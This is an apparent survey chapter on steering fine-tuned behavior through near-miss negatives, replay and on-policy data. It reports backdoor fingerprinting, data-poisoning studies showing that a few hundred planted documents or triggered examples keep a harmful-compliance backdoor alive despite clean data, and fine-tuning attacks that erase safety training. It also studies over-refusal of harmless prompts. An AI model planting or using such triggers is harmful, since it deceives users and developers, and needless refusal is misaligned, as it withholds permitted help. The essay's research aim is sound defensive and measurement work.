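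*CTCC* also states that Instructional Fingerprinting used over 14 times as much natural dialogue, but doesn't specify what it is comparing against. The original Instructional Fingerprinting method used 50 ordinary examples, or five per key, while *CTCC* used 1,000, or two per trigger dialogue. The 14-fold figure matches neither the totals nor the ratios, and may describe the version of Instructional Fingerprinting that the *CTCC* researchers built for their tests.

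### How the number of near misses grows

Earlier research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors tied to a trigger, found that part of the trigger can set off the behavior almost every time if the training data has no negative examples with partial triggers.

Suppose a support chatbot should offer a voucher only when the order is late, the customer is a member, and the customer asks for compensation. If the chatbot weighs the three cues equally, the log-odds of offering a voucher are

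$$z = b + w\,m$$

where $m$ is the number of cues present, $w$ is the effect of each cue and $b$ is the log-odds with none. Suppose training on positives and ordinary conversations brings the rate to 99% with all three cues and 1% with none. The log-odds are then 4.6 and −4.6, so each cue adds 9.2/3, or about 3.1. With two of the three cues, the log-odds are 4.6 − 3.1 = 1.5, and the chatbot offers a voucher 82% of the time. Nothing in the training data penalizes this.

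Now suppose the developer adds near misses that lack exactly one cue, and training lowers the voucher rate on them to 1%. Each cue then has to add 9.2 by itself. The table shows the voucher rate for all six partial combinations.

| Conversation | Without near misses | With near misses that lack one cue |
|---|---|---|
| Late order, member, no request | 82% | 1% |
| Late order, request, not a member | 82% | 1% |
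| Member, request, order on time | 82% | 1% |
| Late order only | 18% | About one in a million |
| Membership only | 18% | About one in a million |
| Request only | 18% | About one in a million |

The developer did not have to write negatives for the last three rows. If the cues simply add up, the near misses closest to the boundary also cover the cases further away.

A rule that needs $k$ cues has $k$ combinations that lack one cue and $2^k - 2$ partial combinations in total. (Ordinary conversations cover the case with no cues.) The same calculation for other values of $k$ gives:

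| Cues needed | Misfires with one cue missing, if there are no near misses | Combinations missing one cue | All partial combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 82% | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 91% | 4 | 14 |
| 6 | 96% | 6 | 62 |
| 10 | 98% | 10 | 1,022 |

Requiring more cues makes a trigger rarer in ordinary use, but in this model it also makes a nearly complete trigger more likely to set off the behavior. With ten cues, a developer writing 500 near misses could include 50 for each of the ten combinations that lack one cue, but could not cover all 1,022 partial combinations even once. Dropping cues at random would be wasteful, because only about 1% of the partial combinations lack exactly one cue.

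A real network doesn't have to add up its cues. It could learn that membership with no other cue earns a voucher, and only a negative example with that same combination would directly contradict this. The teaching dimension differed in the same way earlier between a short list of possible rules and a list of all of them. A reasonable compromise is to train mainly on near misses that lack one cue and to test a sample of the other combinations.

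The position of a cue can matter too. In a second version of the CTCC fingerprint, the trigger was a contradiction between the first and third messages. The suppression set then needed three kinds of near miss instead of one: dialogues whose third message was consistent, dialogues where the first and second messages contradicted each other, and dialogues where the second and third did. In general, if the trigger is a contradiction between one particular pair of $n$ messages, the developer needs $n(n-1)/2$ kinds of near miss, one for each other pair and one for dialogues with no contradiction. That is 6 kinds for four messages and 45 for ten. The second version still responded to every true trigger, but the researchers don't report how often it misfired on each kind of near miss.

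They estimate how often an accidental contradiction would fall in the right place. If every pair of messages is equally likely, the chance is $2/(n(n-1))$ for a conversation with $n$ messages, or one in six for four messages. These odds protect against misfires only if the model has learned that position matters. The training data for the original two-message version contain no contradictions in the wrong position, so the model could just as well have learned to respond to any contradiction.

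### More ordinary data does not dilute the behavior

Near misses affect how sharply a behavior stops at its boundary, but adding ordinary data does little to weaken the behavior after its trigger. In pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents worked about as well in models with 13 billion parameters as in models with 600 million. With 100 documents, the models did not learn the behavior.

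Their fine-tuning experiments used three kinds of examples. The positives were harmful questions with a trigger and a compliant answer. An equal number of harmful questions came without the trigger and with a refusal, and the rest of the data were harmless instructions. Increasing the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the trigger worked. For Llama-3.1-8B, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

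$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of triggered examples. To keep the success rate constant as the dataset grows from $n_1$ to $n_2$, the number of triggered examples has to increase by

$$\Delta\beta=\frac{\ln(\ln n_2/\ln n_1)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

Increasing the dataset size a hundredfold, from 1,000 to 100,000, means between three and four more examples. Souly and colleagues caution that many formulas behave similarly over the range they tested, so the exact formula means little, but the number of examples clearly depends only weakly on dataset size.

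The simple model from earlier, in which ordinary examples push against a behavior in proportion to how often it appears without the trigger, helps explain this. Suppose there are 100 ordinary examples for every triggered one, and the behavior appears in 0.01% of responses without the trigger. The combined push of the ordinary examples is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The triggered examples push harder than that until the model shows the behavior 99% of the time after the trigger.

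Adding ordinary data also doesn't reduce the number of triggered examples the model sees, as long as training goes through the whole dataset. If a developer instead trained for a fixed number of steps, the model would see fewer triggered examples as ordinary data was added, so their share of the dataset would matter.

The number of positives needed also varies with training settings. In a harmless variant, Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. The number of triggered examples needed for a success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90 when they cut the learning rate by a factor of 16.

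These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to keep a behavior in its intended context, but they also suggest that even a large amount of clean data won't suppress a behavior that somebody planted.

The behavior also stayed mostly tied to its trigger. One Llama model, trained on 100 triggered examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It behaved normally on all prompts without a trigger and on 93% of prompts with a similar but false one, although the training data contained no false triggers. The refusals probably helped, because they paired the same kind of harmful question with the opposite response, so the trigger was the main difference between the refusals and the triggered examples. But Souly and colleagues always used as many refusals as triggered examples, so we can't tell whether fewer would have been enough.

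Ordinary data can make a behavior somewhat more specific to its trigger, even without near misses. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an older open model, on several batches of only triggered text, it began to respond to false triggers too. Further training on ordinary text quickly removed most of these false responses, while the response to the true trigger faded slowly. A false trigger presumably produces the behavior more weakly, so a small overall reduction is enough to stop it.

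Once training no longer includes positives, however, ordinary data can eventually remove the behavior. In Llama, the success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 further clean examples. Examples that contradict the behavior can weaken it much faster. For the GPT-3.5 Turbo models that answered in German after a trigger, 100 German questions with English answers reduced the success rate to below 30%, even though none of those questions was meant to teach anything about the trigger. Mixing negatives with the positives is therefore safer than adding them afterward.

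### Tying safe behavior to a secret prompt

A trigger can also protect a model. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data. Harmful requests with compliant answers in those data can undo the model's safety training. The company can add some refusals to the data, but a handful may not be enough. In Wang and colleagues' method, the company puts a secret prompt before each of these refusals during training, then puts the same prompt before every conversation afterward.

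They tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful examples and 11 refusals. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse harmful questions.

| Training | Secret prompt during use | Harmful questions not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | No | 3.27% |
| Harmful examples only | No | 94.91% |
| Plus 11 ordinary refusals | No | 34.91% |
| Plus 11 ordinary refusals | Yes | 33.09% |
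| Plus 11 refusals with the secret prompt | Yes | 3.64% |
| Plus 11 refusals with the secret prompt | No | 26.18% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of 275 questions, which would mean the protected model failed to refuse 10 and the original model 9. The fourth row shows that the secret prompt has almost no effect by itself, so the protection comes from the training. The training protected GPT-3.5 Turbo less completely. Its failure rate was 14.91% with the secret prompt, compared with 60.00% with ordinary refusals and 5.45% for the original model.

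Here refusal is the triggered behavior, so the 11 refusals are the positives and the customer's 100 harmful examples act as negatives. Despite about nine negatives per positive, the model still refused 74% of harmful questions without the secret prompt, compared with 5% when it had no defense. This leakage is welcome in a safety measure, though it would ruin a fingerprint. It probably happened because the model already refused such requests before the customer's training, so the 11 examples only had to preserve that behavior. A ratio of negatives to positives that keeps a new behavior tied to its trigger may therefore be too low for a behavior the model already had.

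The choice of refusals also mattered. The best set, which had one question from each of the test's 11 categories of harm, gave a failure rate of 3.64%. The rate rose to 7.64% with randomly chosen questions and to 20.73% with questions written by a language model. The first set had an advantage because it used the same categories as the test, but the result fits the general pattern that a few examples work better when they cover different cases.

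Wang and colleagues also tried a more realistic dataset, in which the customer's 100 harmful examples came with 1,000 ordinary ones. The model still failed to refuse 72.00% of harmful questions when the ordinary examples were dialogue summaries and 55.64% when they were database queries. Adding the refusals with the secret prompt lowered these rates to 10.55% and 6.91%, while refusals without the prompt lowered them only to 22.55% and 14.55%.

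The weakness of this defense is that it needs the secret prompt in every conversation. Inoculation prompting instead attaches the training prompt to the unwanted behavior, so the model doesn't need a secret prompt to behave well during use. The unwanted behavior may still return when a user's message resembles the training prompt, and ordinary features of the training data can accidentally become triggers in the same way.

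## Refusal: teaching a model what not to refuse

Safety training often makes ordinary words trigger refusals. Developers fine-tune a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the model then tends to refuse some harmless requests too. Researchers have measured this over-refusal more thoroughly than most kinds of leakage, because harmless requests that sound dangerous are easy to write and refusals are fairly easy to recognize.

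Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, illustrate the problem with the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training also pairs refusal with the video, the product endorsement and the words "Can you help me." The model may later refuse to help with an honest video. Harmful intent is the intended feature here, and the wording is the shortcut, in the terms used earlier. A word such as "kill" is much easier to detect than intent.

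### Measuring over-refusal

*XSTest* (2023), led by researchers at Bocconi University, is a widely used test of this problem. It has 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones it should refuse. The safe prompts include words with two meanings ("shoot a photo"), figures of speech ("kill time") and harmless targets ("kill weeds"). The researchers attribute the false refusals they found to lexical overfitting, meaning that models react too strongly to particular words.

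*OR-Bench* (2024) counts a refusal as over-refusal when "a safe and plausible answer is possible." For example, a model should answer a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Cui, Chiang and colleagues automatically generated 80,000 such prompts, about 1,000 of which (OR-Bench-Hard) are difficult even for strong models. They also included 600 toxic prompts that a model should refuse.

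A model can do well on safe prompts and badly on harmful ones, or the reverse. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested several small open models released in 2024. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered 96% of the safe prompts in XSTest, the most of any model, but it also complied with 69% of the harmful requests in another test, AdvBench. Gemma-2-9B complied with only 3% of the harmful requests but answered 76% of the safe prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did fairly well on both, complying with 7% of the harmful requests and answering 85% of the safe prompts.

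The rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* results come from a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. Kim and Kim used a language model as the grader and told it to count any response to a safe prompt that contained a disclaimer or ethical warning as a refusal. A helpful answer with a short warning could count as a refusal under the second method but not the first, so XSTest rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

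### How many safety examples are too many?

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, mixed 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them harmful instructions paired with refusals, into 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples made early open models substantially less harmful without lowering their scores on standard benchmarks. But when trained with 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest.

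Here the refusals are the positive examples and the Alpaca instructions are generic negatives. With ten generic negatives for every refusal, the model still answered ordinary instructions but mishandled more than half of the near misses. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few examples like those in XSTest.

A rough calculation shows why adding refusals can make over-refusal worse. Suppose "kill" appears in 5% of the safety examples and 0.1% of 20,000 ordinary ones. With 100 safety examples, the word appears with a refusal 5 times and with a normal answer 20 times, so a model relying only on this word would refuse 20% of the prompts containing it. With 500 safety examples it would refuse 56%, and with 2,000 it would refuse 83%. Adding 100 harmless prompts about killing weeds or computer processes would reduce the 83% to 45%. Finding 100 more such prompts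 by chance would take another 100,000 ordinary conversations. Real models also use the rest of the sentence, so the exact numbers mean little, but they show how a few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can replace a much larger amount of generic data.

Refusals can also generalize too little. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models to refuse harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others to refuse harmful instructions, such as one to write a guide to breaking in. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often. A model can therefore refuse to help with weeds because of one word and still comply with a harmful request because its format is unfamiliar.

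### The wording of the refusals

The number of safety examples matters less when the responses explain the danger instead of opening with a stock refusal. Kim and Kim took harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and prepared three versions of each response. One had only a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that," one had only an explanation of what was wrong with the request, and one had both. In the main experiment, they mixed 256 of these examples with 1,024 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

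They also tried larger safety sets. The table gives the percentage of XSTest's safe prompts that the models failed to answer properly, averaged over four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Safety examples | Refusal only | Refusal and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 54 | 58 | 30 |
| 512 | 63 | 61 | 30 |
| 1,024 | 67 | 60 | 36 |
| 2,048 | 71 | 62 | 37 |

Over-refusal rose most with bare refusals. It rose by 7 points with explanations alone, and even the largest set of explanations caused less over-refusal than 256 bare refusals or 256 refusals with explanations. The models trained on explanations alone were slightly less safe. With 256 examples, they complied with 3% to 6% of the requests in MaliciousInstruct, a set of harmful instructions, compared with 0% to 3% for models trained on refusals with explanations.

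The apology may not be the main cause. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation, the share of safe prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 71% to 44%, close to the 39% it answered after training on refusals with explanations. A fixed opening gives the model a simple rule to learn, which is to start with those words when a request looks dangerous. The opening can then act as a cue for the rest of the response, much as the opening tag may have done in Saxena's experiments. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised the share Llama answered from 39% to 55%, still well below 71%.

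Kim and Kim also tested whether a refusal statement could become attached to a single word. In each training run, they picked one of five words (drug, kill, money, steal or shoot) and added the statement only to responses to requests containing it, about 51 of the 256. They then tested 50 harmless prompts for each word. On average, Llama answered 61% of the harmless prompts containing the chosen word, compared with 72% when the statement went with one of the other words and 75% when training included no statement. About fifty refusals were enough to make a word a noticeable cue. The effect was not always so specific to the chosen word. For "money," Llama answered 60% of the prompts when training included no statement, 42% when any one of the other words had the statement, and 36% when "money" had it.

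How specific the explanation is also matters. Llama answered 80% of the safe prompts when the explanations named the requested action, such as counterfeiting money, and 66% when they referred only to "this kind of behavior." Naming the action may help the model connect the refusal to the harm instead of the surrounding words. But naming it also raised compliance with the harmful prompts in MaliciousInstruct from 2% to 5%.

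### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Developers also use safety examples to preserve a model's refusals while training it on something else. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, such as math and translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. They drew the safety examples from two public datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered unsafely.

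| Safety examples added | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.24 | 20.24 |
| Random sample | 59.23 | 7.50 |
| Only refusals, balanced across types of harm | 27.89 | 6.04 |
| Chosen by DataRx | 13.70 | 4.31 |

Adding a random 1% from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, nearly tripled the rate of unsafe responses, probably because some of the dataset's own responses are unsafe. In one example that DataRx ranked low, the response begins to explain how to get a friend to eat an insect. Training on that response teaches the model to comply.

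DataRx keeps only refusals of harmful requests, then ranks them, favoring those where the model's own response looks least like a refusal. Much of the improvement on BeaverTails seems to come from the filtering. A simpler method that also kept only refusals, and balanced them across types of harm, achieved 31 points of DataRx's 46-point improvement over the random sample. Ranking accounts for at most the other 14 or so, and perhaps less, because the paper elsewhere reports 17.19% instead of 13.70% for what appears to be the same setting.

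Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data while training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Adding more random data from BeaverTails made the models less safe. A small amount of data from Aegis sharply reduced unsafe responses, but adding more sometimes increased them again, perhaps because the examples covered too narrow a range of risks. As safety improved, over-refusal on XSTest generally increased. This is expected when the chosen examples are all refusals of harmful requests and include no harmless requests that resemble them.

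### Removing the harm and answering what remains

Xue and colleagues made near misses by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep everything else. For example, a request for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open one and retrieve documents "legally and securely." They kept a rewritten prompt only if GPT-4o answered it. The fine-tuned model then learned to refuse the original prompts and answer the rewritten ones.

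They compared 248 of these near misses with about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca. The table shows the results for Llama3-Uncensored, a version of Llama 3 that rarely refuses anything.

| Test | Before training (%) | Refusals plus 22,000 Alpaca examples (%) | Refusals plus 248 near misses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| GSM8K math problems refused | 0 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
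| Database questions refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| Harmful requests in SORRY-Bench not refused | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |
| Harmful requests in HEx-PHI not refused | 84.55 | 0.00 | 2.12 |

The near misses greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model also answered several more harmful requests per hundred. Every refusal rate on harmless requests was still higher for this model than before training, and on OR-Bench-Hard it was more than three times as high, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the starting level.

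The Alpaca results are surprisingly bad. The model refused almost every math problem despite training on 22,000 ordinary answers, while Bianchi and colleagues' models still answered ordinary instructions after training on a similar mixture. Perhaps the loss weights or a short training run gave the Alpaca examples too little influence. If so, the table overstates how much better 248 near misses are than 22,000 generic negatives.

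The reinforcement-learning version of the experiment is a fairer comparison because the Alpaca examples did keep the model from refusing ordinary requests. It refused none of the math problems and 6.67% of the chat requests, about as many as before training. But it refused 98.48% of OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 57.09% when trained with near misses instead. Near misses reduced safety more here, as the share of SORRY-Bench requests the model failed to refuse rose from 8.22% to 25.33%. In all four combinations of model and training method that Xue and colleagues ran, near misses reduced refusals on OR-Bench-Hard from nearly 100% to between 52% and 59%, so this result is more dependable than the contrast on math problems.

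The model also refused more ordinary chat requests when the near misses matched the harmful prompts less closely. When Xue and colleagues trained on looser rewordings, each missing one detail, it refused 54.56% of these requests instead of 21.11%. With rewordings that could drop any number of details, it refused 60.34%, slightly more than with Alpaca. The models trained on looser rewordings were also somewhat safer, failing to refuse about 4% of SORRY-Bench requests instead of 7.95%. The first jump is oddly large, since the missing detail in the paper's example is just the word "legally." I would want to see it repeated before concluding that near misses have to be this close.

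All these rates come from searching responses for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot." An evasive or useless response without such a phrase counts as an answer, whether or not the request was harmful. Training on near misses may therefore have changed how often the model uses these phrases as well as how often it helps. Grading the math answers for correctness would show how many of the new ones were useful.

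### A boundary within one topic

Some developers need a finer distinction than harmful versus harmless requests. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They had the model write its own refusals to harmful political prompts. It produced no refusal for about 20% of the prompts on the first attempt, and retrying with stronger instructions reduced that to 0.2%. This gave 40,401 training examples.

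After four passes through these refusals, with no negative examples, the model refused 84.75% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%. On three general tests of harmful requests, the average rate of unsafe responses fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though the training covered only politics. But the model also refused 185 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest (74%), up from 5 (2%). Tests with only harmful requests would not have shown this over-refusal.

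López-Ávila and colleagues created pairs of prompts on the same subject to teach the boundary. In one pair, the harmless prompt is a question about the Australian Border Force's role in implementing a refugee policy in 2020, and the harmful one is a request to argue that the agency's enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. Whether a model should refuse the second request is debatable, and the researchers say that whoever deploys the model should choose such boundaries.

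One comparison added 4,986 of the harmless prompts to a smaller set of 32,405 refusals, about one for every six or seven refusals. On 1,539 new pairs, false refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals of the harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model therefore answered 443 more harmless prompts and 64 more harmful ones. If both kinds are equally common in use, the change is worthwhile as long as answering a harmful prompt is less than about seven times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If harmless prompts are ten times as common, the limit is about seventy times.

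The effect also appeared in a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, though much of the over-refusal remained. With 5,000 similar examples, false refusals fell from 82.0% to 28.7% and correct refusals from 85.3% to 81.0%. XSTest scores hardly changed in either model. The political near misses reduced false refusals about politics but did little for harmless prompts on other subjects, such as killing weeds.

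López-Ávila and colleagues generated 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording, such as "shoot" in a question about video games. Adding them sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest. However, XSTest shares several of the prompts' 18 categories, including double meanings, figures of speech and harmless targets, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of wording. The effect on safety is unclear, because unsafe responses became rarer according to the paper's main text but more common according to a figure caption.

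General data helped too, especially when the model wrote the answers itself. López-Ávila and colleagues added about 5,000 general prompts, with answers from either an outside dataset or the model itself. With the 32,405 refusals, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% with outside answers and 5.2% with the model's own. With a larger set of 40,293 refusals, it was 25.2% and 4.4%. Repeating some runs with a different random seed changed XSTest results by up to 8 points, so the 20.8-point difference with the larger set is more convincing than the 10-point difference with the smaller one. Training on the model's own answers also led to slightly more unsafe responses on the general tests.

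On-policy answers probably worked better here for a different reason than in the experiments of Kaczér and colleagues, where outside answers could shift the model toward another model's style. López-Ávila and colleagues applied a KL penalty on the harmless answers instead of training the model to imitate them, so the outside answers did not have this effect. Applying the penalty to the model's own answers preserves the predictions it uses when it responds, rather than predictions on outside text that it may rarely use. Filtering may also have helped, because the researchers removed refusals from the on-policy answers but did not check the outside ones.

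## Replay and retain sets: protecting what the model already does

Fine-tuning can make a new behavior appear in the wrong context, take away abilities the model already had, or do both. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. If the chatbot then answers cooking questions in Verilog, the new behavior has leaked. The chatbot may instead keep answering them in English but get more of them wrong, which means it has *forgotten* something.

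The same data often prevents both leakage and forgetting, because both are changes in what the model does outside the intended context. Training on a cooking question paired with the original model's answer discourages the model from replying in Verilog and from giving bad recipes. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, which also covers leakage on that data.

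Data that prevents forgetting may not prevent leakage. Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of answers that mention goblins without the Nerdy prompt from 0.1% to 2% and changes nothing else. The average loss on the original model's answers then rises by about 0.016 per answer, or 0.00005 per token if an answer has 300 tokens. Studies of forgetting deal with increases of around 0.1 per token, nearly two thousand times as large, so a model can pass their tests and still leak noticeably. Negative data also can't protect old abilities inside the intended context. If a model gets worse at math only under the Nerdy prompt, the developer needs positive examples that show good math under that prompt.

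### How replay works

Replay mixes earlier material into new training. In the version Marek and colleagues tested, the developer first freezes a copy of the model and then collects replay text, which can be the original training data, similar public data or text sampled from the frozen copy. Each training step uses a batch of new examples and a batch of replay text, which serves as the negatives in the usual weighted sum of losses. The replay loss can be the ordinary next-token prediction loss or a KL penalty. The two are equivalent on average if the frozen copy wrote the text.

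Representative text is harder to get from a chat model, because it may not have been trained to write user messages. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that begins a text, it produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as the start of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 Verilog examples. A KL penalty on the self-generated text almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked equally well on public data collected for a different model, OLMo 3. But ordinary next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model had to learn an unfamiliar kind of text. Kaczér and colleagues had a similar problem when they mixed in another model's answers.

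These tests measured knowledge, so they don't show whether such text would stop a chat behavior from leaking. Developers who also want to protect conversational behavior can replay conversations. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing the original model's post-training data with conversations and reasoning that the original model generated.

Replay also can't add capacity to a model that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models mainly on English and fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

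### How little replay is enough

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured the effect of small amounts of replay in 1,500 fine-tuning runs. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on web text. They then fine-tuned each on 12 kinds of text, such as scientific papers and emails, using 300,000 to 30 million tokens and replacing 0%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the training mixture with pretraining data. They stopped each run where the loss on new text of the target kind was lowest. This formula predicts the loss on pretraining data afterward:

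$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}^{0} + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pt}}^{0}$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $D$ the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, $N$ the number of parameters and $p$ the share of replay data. The other constants depend on the kind of text. Forgetting grows with $D, because a larger dataset takes longer to learn, and shrinks as the model gets larger. Replay has the same effect in the formula as multiplying the model's size by $1+Bp$.

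For scientific papers from arXiv, $A$ = 1,523, $B$ = 544, $\alpha$ = 0.74, $\beta$ = 0.30 and $E$ = 0.06. Take the model with 109 million parameters and 9 million tokens of papers:

| Replay | Part of the increase that replay can reduce | Total increase in loss | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.210 | 0.27 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.053 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.018 | 0.08 | 8% |

Making 1% of the fine-tuning mix pretraining data removes three quarters of the avoidable forgetting, and raising the share to 5% removes most of the rest. The constant $E$ remains even when all the data is pretraining data. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which is higher during fine-tuning than at the end of pretraining and undoes some of the improvement made in that last stage.

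Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay prevents forgetting, but their formula and constants imply that it removes about 96% of the avoidable forgetting after training on math problems and only about half after training on Wikipedia. There was also more forgetting to prevent with math problems, because they differ much more from web text. The share of replay hardly affected the fine-tuning loss, so adding replay did little to hinder fine-tuning.

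Variety in the replayed data matters even at 1% replay. One run at that level used only about 600,000 pretraining tokens, all different. When Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of pretraining tokens so that the smallest model saw the same ones repeatedly, it started to memorize them and forgot more of everything else.

It also matters what the replay percentage is a percentage of. *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners* (2022) also describes 1% replay, but there it means keeping 1,000 of the 100,000 training examples from each old task. With 50 old datasets, that is 50,000 examples, which could easily outnumber the new ones. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a test with biographies, models kept a substantial amount of their earlier knowledge with 10% replay. For much longer training, *Simple and Scalable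 Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and Gupta, 2024) combined replay with a learning rate that rises again and then falls. This matched the results of retraining from scratch on all the data, both for a 405-million-parameter model that moved from English to German and for a 10-billion-parameter model that moved between two English datasets.

A simple theory suggests why 1% replay can be enough and when it won't be. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model's output as a mixture of an old behavior, with weight $\beta$, and a new one. If supervised training uses only examples of the new behavior, the best $\beta$ is zero, even though the model could represent both. If a fraction $p$ of the examples show the old behavior, the best $\beta$ is $p$, so 1% replay would preserve the old behavior in only 1% of outputs.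 Real models do far better because the prompt usually shows which behavior fits. The replay share forces a tradeoff between the two behaviors only when the same prompt could call for either, as with a KL penalty on the task's own prompts.

Replay can even help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) tested this on models with 150 million parameters, trained on 4 million tokens of math, code or instructions. With the best share of replay, the models did as well as ordinary fine-tuning would with up to 1.87 times as much target data, though only 1.09 times for code. In Llama 3.1 8B, replay raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. Replay helped most when the target material was rare in pretraining. The main drawback is longer training, since a replay share of $\rho$ takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times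 as many steps to cover the same new data. A 1% share adds about 1% more steps, and a 50% share doubles them.

### Why on-policy training forgets less

Developers can also reduce forgetting by training on answers that change the model less. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it has just produced, called on-policy data. Supervised fine-tuning usually uses answers from people or from another model.

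Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B, which learned math, science questions and tool use, and on a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model, which learned to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare ones that did equally well on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on older tasks nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning could not match it on the new task without losing old abilities, most sharply in math.

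Forgetting depended closely on how far the model had moved from its original answers to prompts from the *new* task. The measure that predicted it best was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. Shenfeld and colleagues first studied this in a small network that learned to tell even digits from odd ones, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned earlier. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the parameters had changed. In the language models, it explained 71%.

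On-policy training tends to keep this shift small because it reweights answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives a correct answer A 30% of the time, another correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers leads to A 75% of the time and B 25%. The divergence of this new distribution from the original is ln(1/0.4) = 0.92, the lowest possible for a model that is always correct. If a supervised dataset happens to contain only B, the divergence is ln(1/0.1) = 2.30, although accuracy is the same. (This is the divergence in the opposite direction from the one above. In the digit task, it predicted forgetting almost as well.)

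The choice of training answers seems to affect forgetting more than the choice of algorithm does. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which fully correct labels were closest to the network's original predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Later work supports the advantage of on-policy data but raises doubts about whether smaller KL divergence explains it. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on an arithmetic game. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on the game by 25.5 points but lowered average accuracy on other tasks by 36.4 points, while reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the game by 60.4 points without lowering accuracy on other tasks. But across their smaller models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. When Llama-3.2-1B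 was trained on general-knowledge questions, its own initial answers produced a smaller divergence than another model's answers (39.3 versus 48.4) but more forgetting (34.6 points versus 28.9).

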